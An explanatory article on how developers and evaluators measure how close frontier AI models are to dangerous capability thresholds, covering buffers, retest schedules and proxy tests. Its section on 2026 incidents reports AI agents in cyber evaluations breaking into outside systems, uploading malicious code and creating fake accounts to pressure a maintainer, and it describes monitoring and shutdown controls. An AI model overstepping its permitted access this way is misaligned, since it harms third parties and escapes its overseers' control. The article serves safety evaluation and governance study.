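# Measuring how close an AI model is to a dangerous capability threshold without crossing it

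## Capability thresholds and why evaluators stop short of them

AI developers and government bodies test the most advanced AI models for abilities that could help someone cause great damage, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computer systems. Since 2023, the leading developers have published policies that tie the results of these tests to decisions about training, security and release. The policies set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a developer or regulator judges that a model could contribute to severe harm without added safeguards. A developer can release a model below the threshold with ordinary protections but needs stronger ones before releasing a model that reaches it. For the most serious thresholds, some developers have committed to halting work until they have those stronger protections.

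Developers need time to build stronger protections, so they want to know that a model is approaching a threshold before it gets there. Evaluators can seldom find out by having the model do the dangerous thing. They instead estimate the distance from results on safer tasks, trials with human participants, partial progress on long tasks, and trends across earlier models. How much to trust this indirect evidence depends first on what the thresholds are and what a test can prove.

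### Three published thresholds

Google DeepMind calls its main thresholds Critical Capability Levels (CCLs). Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company identifies the main foreseeable paths by which a model could cause severe harm, then defines the CCL as the smallest set of capabilities a model would need to do so. A model reaches the CCL for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it gives people with low to medium resources enough uplift, in a set of reference scenarios, to produce "additional expected harm at severe scale". Uplift is how much better a person performs with the model than with the tools they already had. Google excludes all generative AI from those earlier tools.

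OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds in each area it tracks. A model reaches High if it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and Critical if it opens a new kind of route with no ready precedent. Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. In cybersecurity, a model reaches Critical if it can find and build working zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws unknown to the software's maker) of every severity "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention". It also reaches Critical if it can devise a new kind of attack on hardened targets and carry it out from start to finish, given only a goal.

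Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, set out in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), if it can significantly help "individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use a known weapon with serious potential for catastrophe. The higher one, which Anthropic revised in May 2026, concerns new weapons whose consequences could match or exceed those of COVID-19. A model reaches it if a well-funded team could use the model instead of recruiting one of the perhaps hundreds of world-leading specialists.

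These thresholds describe what would happen in the world if certain people had the model, or if the model acted alone. None includes a test score, and they leave a good deal to judgement, such as how much help is significant and how many systems count as many. Their baselines also differ. OpenAI's High threshold in biology compares the model with the tools of 2021, while Anthropic's threshold for new weapons gives a world with the best AI models of 2023 as an example, so a model has to be somewhat more capable to count as an improvement under Anthropic's threshold. Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold, and Google expects its assessments to involve some subjective analysis.

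An evaluator can, at least in principle, test OpenAI's Critical wording for cyber by running the model and observing what it does. Google's and Anthropic's wordings for weapons are about people, so direct evidence on them requires testing the model with human participants.

### What a pass proves, and what a failure proves

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that a demonstrated capability sets a lower bound, since the model can do at least that much. The bound applies only to the kind of task tested. A model that answers 60% of one set of cybersecurity questions correctly will probably do about as well on similar questions, but that score doesn't show how well it could attack a defended company network.

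A failure carries less weight, because the model might have succeeded with a better prompt, better software tools, more computing time or further training. Evaluators call the effort they put into drawing out a model's best performance elicitation. Let $p(m)$ be the model's success rate under some method of elicitation $m$. The ability that matters for safety is the highest value of $p(m)$ over all the methods $M$ that a determined user could try. The tester tries a smaller set $T$, and

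$$\max_{m \in T} p(m) \le \max_{m \in M} p(m).$$

The test measures the left side, subject to random variation between runs. The two sides may be equal, but we can't tell from the test result whether they are.

Ruling a threshold in means showing that the model has reached it, and one sufficiently realistic success may be enough. Ruling it out means showing that the model is below it, which requires an argument that covers methods nobody has tried. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which the company replaced in February 2026, gives an unusually explicit account of what such an argument needs. Anthropic committed to making the case that it had mapped the likely threats without omitting a substantial one. It had to run tests that gave strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills, and check that failures came from the model and not from a flaw in the test. It also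 had to show that researchers with a realistic attacker's resources could not get useful results from versions of the model without the safety training that might hide an ability. Finally, it had to forecast informally how much the results would rise before the next round of testing because of further training and better elicitation.

If Anthropic could not make that case, it would act as though the model had crossed the threshold. A model could therefore receive the stronger safeguards without anyone having shown it to be dangerous, and the company expected that this might go on for a substantial period. "Cannot rule out" is thus a distinct finding. In August 2026, OpenAI used the phrase about Astra, then an unreleased model, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It did not conclude that Astra had reached the Critical cybersecurity threshold until some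 weeks later, after more tests.

Evaluators can sometimes rule out a dangerous capability by testing for an easier one that it requires. Under the same 2025 policy, Anthropic treated a model as below its thresholds for automated AI research if it could not perform a wide range of software engineering tasks that take two to eight hours. The inference is sound as long as the harder ability requires the easier one. The method stops working once models pass the easier test, because they may still lack the harder ability.

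### Units of distance

Developers have used several scales to describe how near a model is to a threshold, and the simplest is a test score. According to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), OpenAI reported that GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025 on a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the solver breaks into a prepared system to find a hidden piece of text, and that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. OpenAI expected the climb to continue and began planning as though each new model could reach its High threshold. The rise of 49 points in three months was a good reason to prepare, but it did not show how far the models were from High. OpenAI defines High by what a model can do to real targets, so somebody has to judge which score on an exercise corresponds to that.

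Effective compute is a more general scale that combines training computation and algorithmic improvements in one number. As Anthropic defined it, a model has gained a factor of K in effective compute when its performance on the relevant tasks has improved as much as it would have if the developer had trained the earlier model with K times the computation. In Anthropic's example, three times the computation and three times the algorithmic efficiency multiply to a ninefold increase, and progress at double that rate would produce an 81-fold increase over the same period. The 2025 policy required a full assessment when a model reached a fourfold gain over the last model to undergo one. If a model came out just below a threshold, the officer in charge could limit further training to less than a fourfold gain. Anthropic also called the measurement of effective compute an open research question.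 Even a good measurement shows only how far a model has advanced since the last test, not how close it is to a dangerous capability threshold.

Some improvements come after training, as people find better prompts and build better tools around a model. Anthropic had no metric for these, so it measured them by time, and six months' worth triggered a new assessment regardless of effective compute. Google's scheme also takes time into account, since the company sets alert thresholds below its CCLs to catch models that might reach a CCL before the next assessment. Calendar time is easy to count and useful for planning, but it doesn't distinguish slow progress from fast progress over the same six months.

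The last unit is the amount of human help the model still needs, which has the advantage of appearing in the threshold definitions themselves. At OpenAI's High level in biology, the model helps a novice create a known threat. At Critical, under one of two alternative wordings, a model connected to laboratory equipment completes the whole process without human intervention. Models between these levels need a person for some steps, which a tester can count. But the steps differ in difficulty, so a model that needs help with only one may still be far from Critical if only a handful of experts can provide that help.

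### Reasons for stopping short

The most direct way to measure how close a model is to a threshold would be to let it try the whole task. For biological weapons, a successful test of Anthropic's lower threshold would end with an amateur having a weapon. Less complete tests also produce dangerous material, such as a transcript in which a model gives sound advice on making a weapon. In cybersecurity, a model that reached the Critical threshold in a test by developing zero-day exploits would leave testers with working exploits for systems that people depend on.

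Some tests of whether a model has crossed a threshold would be illegal. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bars its member states from developing or producing biological weapons, and statutes such as the UK's Biological Weapons Act 1974 make it a crime for individuals. Cybersecurity leaves more room for legal testing, because companies regularly hire people to attack their systems. But attacking a system without the owner's permission is an offence in most countries, and the operators of "many hardened real-world critical systems" are unlikely to all give permission.

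Nuclear weapons capabilities are hard to evaluate for a different reason. An evaluator needs the correct answers to grade a model's responses, and governments keep many of those answers secret. OpenAI follows nuclear and radiological capabilities as a research area without fixed thresholds, and plans to respond to them in consultation with the US government because handling classified information is complex.

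All of these reasons were familiar before 2026. That summer, several tests went wrong in a way that gave evaluators another reason to stop short of a threshold. A test of whether a model can attack real systems may become an attack on them.

### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, announced that an autonomous AI system had broken into its infrastructure, but it did not know which model was responsible. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that OpenAI then acknowledged the models were its own, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, and that it had deliberately reduced their safeguards for an evaluation. The agents (models that use tools to work through many steps on their own) had carried out tens of thousands of actions over a weekend. Nobody had told them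 to target Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the safeguards were reduced to allow full testing of cyber risks, and that the models also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI concluded that the guardrails in its public products would have detected the activity as unsafe.

The second case involved the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government evaluator that tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities, often before their release. On 28 July its security staff noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. The institute had run a single cybersecurity challenge 122 times across several models, and in 10 runs an agent had taken unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations, according to its *Incident Report* of August 2026. An agent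 running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 took most of these actions, and one running on GPT-5.6 Sol took a couple, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to somebody else's software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it (AISI, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident*, 2026). The institute found that no real-world harm resulted.

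AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off some of the developers' safeguards to see the models' maximum capabilities. It had not explicitly told the agents what they were forbidden to do online. The institute lists this omission among the possible contributing factors, and the law firm Pinsent Masons highlights it.

Anthropic disclosed four further incidents, separate from the AISI case, between 30 July and 9 September. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic describes Claude models that broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had given the models internet access. In one incident, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned, meaning that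 the models had not acted as their developer intended, because they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued the task recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment.

The evaluators first responded by pausing work. The AI Security Institute (AISI) suspended its highest-risk cyber evaluations and resumed most of its testing only at the end of September. By then it had tightened its controls on internet access, begun to monitor evaluations as they ran, and reassessed the design of the tests and their environments, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Mills and Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, report that Anthropic suspended outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models and briefly paused its own evaluations. For several weeks it also stopped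 the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and agreed to an independent review by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI committed to a two-week pause in reinforcement learning.

OpenAI made its later changes in response to both the Hugging Face incident and the results from Astra. On 7 August it announced isolated testing environments, restricted access to networks and tools, and monitoring of Astra whenever it acted as an agent, whether in training, evaluation or use. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the overhead of the new monitoring at about 20% of computing power. By November, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI was training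 models without an internet connection, with monitors that automatically halted the work if a model reached the network, and could stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

AISI and OpenAI had both removed protections with good reason, since a low score proves little if the model refuses to attack or cannot reach the tools a criminal would use. But the conditions that make a test informative about a model's limits are largely the ones that make it dangerous, and the danger grows as models approach the threshold.

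### The case for a full test

One might instead conclude that evaluators should find a way to run the full test, since only that would settle the question. Every indirect method assumes a link between performance on a safe task and the ability to do the dangerous one. If a model can fail the safe task but still succeed at the dangerous one, its developer may release it without the protections it needs. The opposite error leads the developer to hold back a useful product unnecessarily. Safe tasks alone can't show which error is occurring, because that would require comparing their results with performance on the dangerous task.

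Google and OpenAI both have thresholds for AI research that include effects an evaluator can confirm only after they occur. One of Google's CCLs requires that the model "has been used to accelerate AI development" and that progress has sped up substantially as a result. OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement includes what the company calls a lagging indicator, a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI also provides a leading indicator, a research agent of superhuman ability, which testers can look for beforehand.

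This argument is hard to resist when the model passes, but a model that fails a full test has failed with only one set of prompts and tools. The evaluator would have taken the risk and still couldn't rule out that the model had reached the threshold. A real success doesn't always settle the matter either. GPT-5.6 Sol took part in an actual intrusion into a company, and OpenAI still listed it at High in August. The stronger unreleased model may have done much of the work. A break-in at one company also falls short of the first route to Critical, which requires working exploits in many hardened systems. A single attack could satisfy the second route, but someone would still have to judge whether the attack was new in kind and the target was hardened.

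The part of the argument that still holds supports realistic testing. In cybersecurity, evaluators can do this by having models attack simulated networks or real systems whose owners have consented. These tests are safer but provide weaker evidence. AISI had given its agents access to the open internet because attackers have it. Under tighter controls, a model's failure is easier to attribute to the controls, and unless the test environment replaces what they remove, evaluators will tend to overestimate how far the model is from the threshold.

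## How a safety buffer and a retest schedule are set

A full round of dangerous-capability tests can take about a month, and the model may keep improving during and after it. A model that tests well below a capability threshold in one round could be above it by the next. Developers therefore set an alert threshold below the capability threshold. The alert threshold is a test result or judgement that triggers a closer assessment, and the distance between the two thresholds is the safety buffer. Developers then retest often enough that a model cannot go from below the alert threshold to above the capability threshold between tests, and they decide in advance what to do when a model reaches the alert threshold.

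Whether a safety buffer works depends on how wide it is compared with the progress a model makes between tests. Two developers briefly published figures for both.

### The rules of 2023 and 2024

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in September 2023, Anthropic said it would test a model after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run. It would also test every three months to catch gains from better tools and from fine-tuning (further training after the main run). It aimed for a sixfold buffer, meaning that the tests should trigger when a model still needed about six times as much effective compute to become dangerous.

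Suppose a model would reach the capability threshold at 600 units of effective compute. A sixfold buffer puts the alert threshold at 100. If Anthropic tests the model at 99 units, just below the alert threshold, the next test comes at four times that, or 396 units. The model then triggers the alert, and its effective compute can still grow by a factor of about 1.5 before it reaches 600. A threefold buffer would put the alert threshold at 200 units. A model tested at 199 would reach 796 before the next test, passing the capability threshold without warning.

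If the buffer is a factor $B$ and the developer retests after every factor $I$, the room left in the worst case is a factor of $B/I$. This ratio must be greater than one because testing takes time. Anthropic made its buffer larger than its interval so that it could safely continue training while the evaluations ran. The spare factor of 1.5 would also have had to cover any gains from better prompts and tools since the last test.

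The first version of Google's Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, set a similar rule. Google aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute, which it roughly equated with a model 2 to 2.5 times as large, and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. It planned to use tests that it was confident a model would pass before coming within a sixfold increase in compute, or three months of fine-tuning, of a CCL. The guaranteed buffer was therefore no larger than the interval between tests. In the example above, a model tested at 99 units would next be tested at 594, with almost no room left. A model could also gain nearly sixfold in compute and nearly three months of fine-tuning between two tests, and Google did not say whether the buffer covered both together. Google may have intended a larger buffer, but it gave no figure.

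Both rules also require the developer to know how far below the dangerous level a model can first pass a given test. Anthropic proposed to track effective compute with general measures, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. To place a biology test six times below the threshold on that scale, the developer has to estimate how much more training would take a model from passing the test to being able to help someone make a weapon. Nobody had a model above the threshold to check that estimate against. The rules also depend on fairly steady progress, since a sudden jump in capability could take a model past any buffer.

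### What an alert sets in motion

Anthropic's 2023 policy described in unusual detail what would follow an alert. If the company already had the security measures for the next level of risk, it would activate them and continue training. If it didn't, it would pause training and investigate whether the alert was justified. If the model really was close to the threshold, training would stay paused until the measures were ready. If the model had already passed the threshold, the company would immediately lock down access to its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and senior staff would decide whether the danger justified deleting them.

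If the investigation instead showed that the test had been too cautious and the true buffer was more than sixfold, Anthropic would write new tests and amend the policy, with its board's approval, before resuming training. If a model already on sale turned out to be more capable than its tests had indicated, Anthropic planned to stop offering it to new customers and check existing uses for serious risks. It expected that the buffer would usually make it unnecessary to withdraw the model.

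In 2024, Google left itself more choice about what to do if a model reached the alert before safeguards were ready. The company could pause further development or deployment, or add other protocols, such as more precise tests. Either way, it had to ensure that no model reached a CCL without appropriate security.

### Why the numbers went away

Anthropic replaced its sixfold buffer with informal forecasts in October 2024, after about 13 months. The changelog in its current policy explains that the science of evaluations was "not currently mature enough to make confident predictions about the precise buffer". The company also stopped relying on tests specified in advance, because these could miss new risks or prove too conservative, and because its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. Staff instead had to make a positive case that a model was far enough from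 each threshold.

Anthropic kept the fourfold trigger but lengthened the time interval from three months to six. It had found that testing every three months forced teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over thorough ones and over developing better methods. Frequent tests give no protection if they miss the capability. But a longer interval needs a wider buffer, and Anthropic doubled the interval in the same revision that removed the buffer's stated size. The fourfold trigger would still catch rapid progress in training, but improvements in prompts and tools could now accumulate for twice as long.

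In the May 2025 version, Anthropic still included headroom for the possibility that someone would steal a model, or modify it through the company's own fine-tuning products, in the months after testing. Anthropic wrote that these effects were very difficult to estimate given the state of research. The 2026 policy moves away from using fixed thresholds to trigger specified safeguards and sets a reporting schedule instead. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. It adds a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. Outsiders can check whether the reports arrive on time, but they can't repeat the calculation with 600 units because the policy no longer includes the numbers.

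### How Google's current framework works

Google's version 3.1, published in April 2026, has no fixed multiples either, and the company's releases largely determine when it tests. Google fully assesses a new frontier model before first releasing it outside the company. For later versions of the same model, it starts with a quicker check of characteristics such as size and general benchmark performance, and may run a light set of dangerous-capability tests. It repeats the full assessment if the new version is materially more capable and the improvement could undermine Google's reasons for considering the risk acceptable.

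The full assessment centres on early warning evaluations, which are tests built around particular ways that someone could use a model to cause severe harm. The alert threshold for each CCL can draw on test results, expert assessments and other information, so experts could raise the alert even when no single score had reached a set level. Using expert judgement makes sense because the CCLs themselves contain no scores. The drawback is that outsiders can't tell where the alert threshold lies, beyond Google's description of it as "marginally earlier" than the CCL. If progress speeds up so much that the buffer looks inadequate, Google may test more often or adjust the alert threshold.

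Google also treats the speed-up in its own AI research as evidence of how near its models are to the critical capability levels (CCLs) for AI research. It does so because, unlike with weapons, it does not expect any other group to put significantly more effort into this work than it does.

Version 3.1 also introduced Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs), at which a model could contribute to significant but not severe harm. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025, updated April 2026) presents them as a way to spot less extreme risks sooner. Like the CCL, the TCL for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons concerns people with low to medium resources, but it covers less destructive attacks. Another TCL concerns a model's ability to discover and use details of its own situation and to get around basic oversight. A model reaches this level when Google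 cannot rule out that the model would significantly undermine human control without further safeguards. Google has set no TCL for cyber attacks or harmful manipulation.

Unlike an alert threshold, a TCL marks a danger in its own right, so a model that reaches one needs proportionate safeguards even if it is nowhere near a CCL. Reaching the weapons TCL probably also shows that a model is closer to a CCL, because a model that helps with smaller attacks has presumably come part of the way towards helping with severe ones, though Google doesn't say how far.

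### Moving the alert

When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google assesses how close the model is to the critical capability level (CCL) and writes a response plan. Most plans focus on safeguards. But if Google judges that the risk is still acceptable and the model is still far from the CCL, it may move the alert threshold instead.

There are practical reasons to let a developer raise an alert threshold after a model reaches it. Later models will probably reach it too, and an alert that goes off for every model cannot identify the one that is dangerously close. The developer also set the original threshold before it had such a model to examine, and it may have learned something from the closer assessment. METR, the evaluator formerly called ARC Evals, accepted much of this reasoning in an example protocol it published in 2024 for testing whether models can cause harm autonomously. It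 advised developers to set their first thresholds very conservatively. It expected that when a model crossed one, the right response would often be to pause and develop better tests rather than take expensive action against risks that might not exist.

METR also warned that a developer that rewrites a test after a model has crossed the line may be under intense pressure to get a particular answer, and could easily design the new test to produce it. The public commitment then loses much of its force, because it was meant to bind the company before it knew the result. METR wanted independent experts, and the public where possible, to scrutinise both the new tests and their results.

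Google's framework doesn't require that much. The company involves outside experts "as needed", and it makes no commitment to publish its alert thresholds or to announce that it has moved one. It also doesn't have to pause development while it decides, whereas Anthropic would have had to under its 2023 policy. By the earlier arithmetic, a developer with a true sixfold buffer that moves the alert from 100 units to 200 has a threefold buffer left, which is too small for a fourfold retest interval. Moving the alert is therefore safe only if the buffer was wider than it needed to be, and the evidence for that has to come from something other than the test the model has just passed. Moving the alert is defensible if a careful assessment provides that evidence, but people outside Google can't tell whether the company has met this condition.

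### Better scales for the gap

A change to an alert threshold would be easier to judge if everyone could see how large it was. Most tests don't allow this, because ten points at the bottom of a scale may represent much less progress than ten points near the top. METR argued for a continuous and evenly spaced measure of dangerous capability, which would let a developer state its buffer, study how scores rise with effective compute, and forecast when a model will need safeguards.

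Its example sorts tasks into seven levels by how long they take a person. Level 0 contains tasks of one to four minutes, and each further level covers tasks four times as long, up to level 6 at 64 to 256 hours. If $s_i$ is the model's average success rate at level $i$, the score $L$ and the corresponding horizon $H$ in hours are

$$L = \sum_{i=0}^{6} s_i, \qquad H = \frac{4^{L}}{60}.$$

One of METR's illustrative models always succeeds at level 0, succeeds 94%, 80%, 50% and 10% of the time at the next four levels, and never succeeds above that. Its score is 3.34, which gives a horizon of about 1.7 hours. The developer adjusts a score for changes that could occur before the next test, such as further training or better elicitation, and then compares it with a threshold.

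As a very cautious reference point, METR considered it unlikely that a model with a horizon below one hour would pose a risk of catastrophe above 0.1%, even after a further fourfold increase in scale. METR did not think it could defend a figure for where serious danger begins, and it had not verified that the score rises smoothly with effective compute.

A model's horizon may also not reflect the ability that matters. Another of METR's illustrative models succeeds at 20% of the longest tasks but is unreliable on short ones, and has a horizon of 2.8 hours. A third has a horizon of 8.2 hours but never completes a task longer than 16 hours. If one success on a month-long task would be enough to cause harm, the model with the shorter horizon is more dangerous.

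*Precursory Capabilities* (2025), from Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, proposes that developers describe the gap by identifying the smaller skills a model would need in order to have a dangerous capability. Developers would arrange these skills in zones that run from basic abilities towards a "red line", and each skill could trigger a commitment in a company's safety policy. They would also report the skills to government institutes as soon as they found them, before releasing the model, and the institutes would warn each other. Shared zones would make it easier to compare companies, twelve of which had published safety policies by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

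If a model lacks a listed skill, evaluators can rule out the dangerous capability, as Anthropic did when it used software engineering tasks to rule out automated AI research. But a model might reach the capability without that skill, by a route nobody had listed. The zones also rank how close models are to the threshold without measuring the remaining distance. A model with four of five precursors may acquire the last one in a month or not for years.

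The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way for developers to comply with the AI Act, expresses the gap partly in time. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the code, developers of the most advanced models define risk tiers and estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, but must explain their assumptions. They also run a full assessment before release and lighter tests at trigger points they choose and justify, such as after a set amount of time or training compute.

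The code also calls for a safety margin. According to the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, a developer has to quantify the margin by taking into account gaps and limitations in its evaluations and the risk that its safeguards fall short. Anthropic's sixfold buffer was mainly an allowance for growth between tests, while the European margin also allows for the possibility that the test result was wrong.

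### When a test misses the crossing

A wrong result can quickly use up a buffer. In the 600-unit example, the test at 396 units triggers the alert. If that test had missed the capability, the next one would have come at 1,584 units, long after the model had crossed the threshold.

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, built a mathematical model of such misses. They place all dangers on one scale of severity and assume that a test can fail to detect an ability the AI system has but never reports one it lacks. Let $y_t$ be the system's true level of danger at time $t$ and $\hat{y}$ the highest level that the tests detect. The sensitivity $r(u)$ describes how readily the tests detect danger at level $u$. The probability that the tests find nothing above some level $y$ is then

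$$P(\hat{y} \le y) = \exp\left(-\int_{y}^{y_t} r(u)\,du\right).$$

The integral adds up the sensitivity of all the tests between $y$ and the true level. The more testing there is in that range, the smaller the chance that every test misses.

Testing can fail in two ways in this model: the estimate of danger can fall short of the true level (bias), and the tests can detect a crossed threshold late (lag). Bova and colleagues illustrate both with a danger scale from 0 to 10, a threshold at 5, and systems that become more dangerous by one unit per time step. A sensitive set of tests detects the crossing after 0.5 steps on average. A set with a quarter of the sensitivity misses the crossing in just under 10% of cases and takes 1.5 steps to detect it in the rest.

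They then let the sensitivity of both sets drop to 0.1 above level 6, as if the evaluators had run out of money for harder tests. The published results fit initial sensitivities of 2 and 0.5. By the time a system reaches level 10, the chance that the weaker set has missed the crossing is

$$e^{-(0.5 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 4)} = e^{-0.9} \approx 0.41,$$

while for the stronger set it is $e^{-2.4}$, or about 0.09. The stronger set copes because it tests well between levels 5 and 6, just past the threshold. When the threshold itself lies beyond the point where testing drops off, both sets miss the crossing more than 80% of the time. Tests below a threshold can show that a system is approaching it, but they can't detect the crossing.

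Bova and colleagues advise against putting all the effort into tests around the threshold. An evaluator who does so learns little while systems are still far from it, and may take the lack of information as a sign that there is no hurry. If the evaluator instead tests only near the current level of ability and underestimates that level, the next tests will target the wrong level and the errors will accumulate. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing a fixed budget between the two kinds of test and starting early, because an evaluator who delays must spend more in less time and with less knowledge of the trend.

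Bova and colleagues also describe how commercial pressure could undo this. In one simulation, developers pay for good tests at first, then cut back as competition grows. The estimates stay accurate for a while, so the danger seems well understood, but they fall far behind just after systems pass the threshold. A developer with a deadline may also dismiss an early warning as a false alarm and design new tests to justify the dismissal. This is METR's worry about rewritten tests, and the new tests would also distort later estimates.

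The advice to divide the budget seems sound even if the numbers are only illustrative. The assumption of no false alarms is harder to accept, because it removes the main reason a developer might have for setting an alert higher. To set a real buffer with the model, a developer would also need to know how often a test misses an ability the AI has. Bova and colleagues found that rate hard to infer from published evaluations by Apollo Research and METR.

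## Stand-in tests of knowledge and component skills

An alert threshold needs a test that a model will pass before it becomes dangerous. Most of these tests use proxy tasks, which are safer tasks that evaluators substitute for the dangerous one because they expect success on one to correlate with success on the other. A proxy might be a multiple-choice exam about viruses or an exercise in opening an account with a simulated cloud provider. Failing a well-chosen proxy is fairly strong evidence that a model lacks the dangerous capability, but passing is much weaker evidence that the model has it.

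### Choosing a proxy

Evaluators start from a threat and work back to something they can test. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) shows how a developer could do this for cyber attacks. The developer first specifies an attacker, a kind of harm and a target. In the paper's example, a person without technical expertise uses a model to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure as well as a cybersecurity apprentice could. The developer then chooses separate capture-the-flag exercises for finding flaws and for exploiting them, and compares the results with those of human apprentices. It also has to explain why the exercises are a good indicator of real proficiency, using expert opinion or experiments with people.

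Most paths to harm have many steps, and a model adds little danger by helping with a step that attackers already find easy. Evaluators therefore look for bottlenecks, the steps that stop most would-be attackers today. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, includes this as one of three approaches in its report *Frontier Capability Assessments*.

The approach that takes the fewest resources is a relative capability assessment, in which the developer compares a new model with an older one it already considers safe. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology tests, it is probably no more dangerous. This works well for models behind the frontier but less well for a model near a threshold, where a small gain on a test could correspond to a meaningful gain in dangerous ability.

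In a bottleneck assessment, the developer tests for the specific ability that attackers lack, such as practical laboratory skill. The developer often uses human expert performance as the dividing line. If a novice using the model performs well below that level on the key tasks, the developer takes this as evidence that the bottleneck is still in place. This inference assumes that people well below expert level can't cause unacceptable harm.

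A threat simulation covers a large part of the scenario, for example by having novices attempt a safe version of the laboratory work with and without the model. The developer no longer has to guess which step is the bottleneck. But simulations are expensive, and they use proxies for the most dangerous parts. The organisers also give participants a laboratory, materials and a clear goal, all of which a real attacker would have to find alone.

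A developer can start with the cheapest of these approaches and move to a more expensive, more realistic one when the cheaper one can't rule out the danger. But the Frontier Model Forum notes that developers often run several at once.

### Testing for hazardous knowledge

The best-known public proxy is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, or WMDP. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan et al., 2024) describes a set of 4,157 four-option multiple-choice questions, with 1,520 on biology, 2,225 on cybersecurity and 412 on chemistry. A later version cut the set to 3,668. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions after working out what an attacker would need to know at each stage, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. The work cost more than $200,000.

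The questions were going to be public, so the writers had to leave out the most hazardous knowledge and ask about knowledge that precedes it, is closely related to it or forms part of it. The team then removed any question that experts flagged as sensitive. Two more specialists checked each biology and chemistry question, and the team assessed the whole set against US export controls with help from outside lawyers.

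GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, answered 82% of the biology questions correctly, 60% of the chemistry questions and 52% of the cybersecurity questions. Guessing would give 25%. Models have since improved. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the chemical and biological knowledge of twelve commercial models from four families, released over 41 months, and found that it rose within every family. The paper used item response theory, a statistical method that estimates ability from answers while accounting for each question's difficulty.

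According to Li and colleagues, a low score probably means that a model lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but a high-scoring model may still be unable to combine what it knows into a working sequence of steps. It may also have memorised the answers, since many of the biology questions come from open-access papers that were probably in its training data.

Keeping the questions harmless creates another problem. Some of the biology questions cover material that a person with little skill could easily find online, so a model that has learned it may provide no uplift. A high score is a reason to look more closely. Li and colleagues suggest that a set score on WMDP should trigger more thorough tests by biosecurity experts, which would make that score an alert threshold.

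Knowledge may not be the main obstacle to making a biological weapon, because attackers also need equipment and materials. Li and colleagues argue that laboratory automation and outsourcing may make these easier to obtain, and that some knowledge helps people get around the remaining obstacles. This is a good reason to keep testing knowledge, but it doesn't make knowledge a good measure of danger. Jin and colleagues measured each model's knowledge, how well it resisted misuse, and how usable its harmful answers were when it complied. The correlations among the three ranged from 0.33 to 0.56, so a knowledge score alone would be a poor guide to the other two.

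### Testing practical skill

Experiments often fail for reasons that textbooks don't cover, and a novice may not know what went wrong. Troubleshooting is therefore a plausible bottleneck, and evaluators can test it without anyone making anything dangerous. In the Virology Capabilities Test, evaluators give a model practical problems from virology laboratories, often with an image, and compare its answers with those of expert virologists.

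AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 gives results from the institute's own troubleshooting tests, which consist of open-ended questions about common problems in experiments. Human experts scored 44% on the biology questions and 38% on the chemistry questions. A model first beat the experts in mid-2024. By late 2025 every frontier model AISI tested could beat them, and the best scored almost 90% higher than the experts, or a little over 80% against a baseline of 44%. On three sets of questions with images, experts scored 42%, 48% and 64%, and models did not overtake them until mid-2025.

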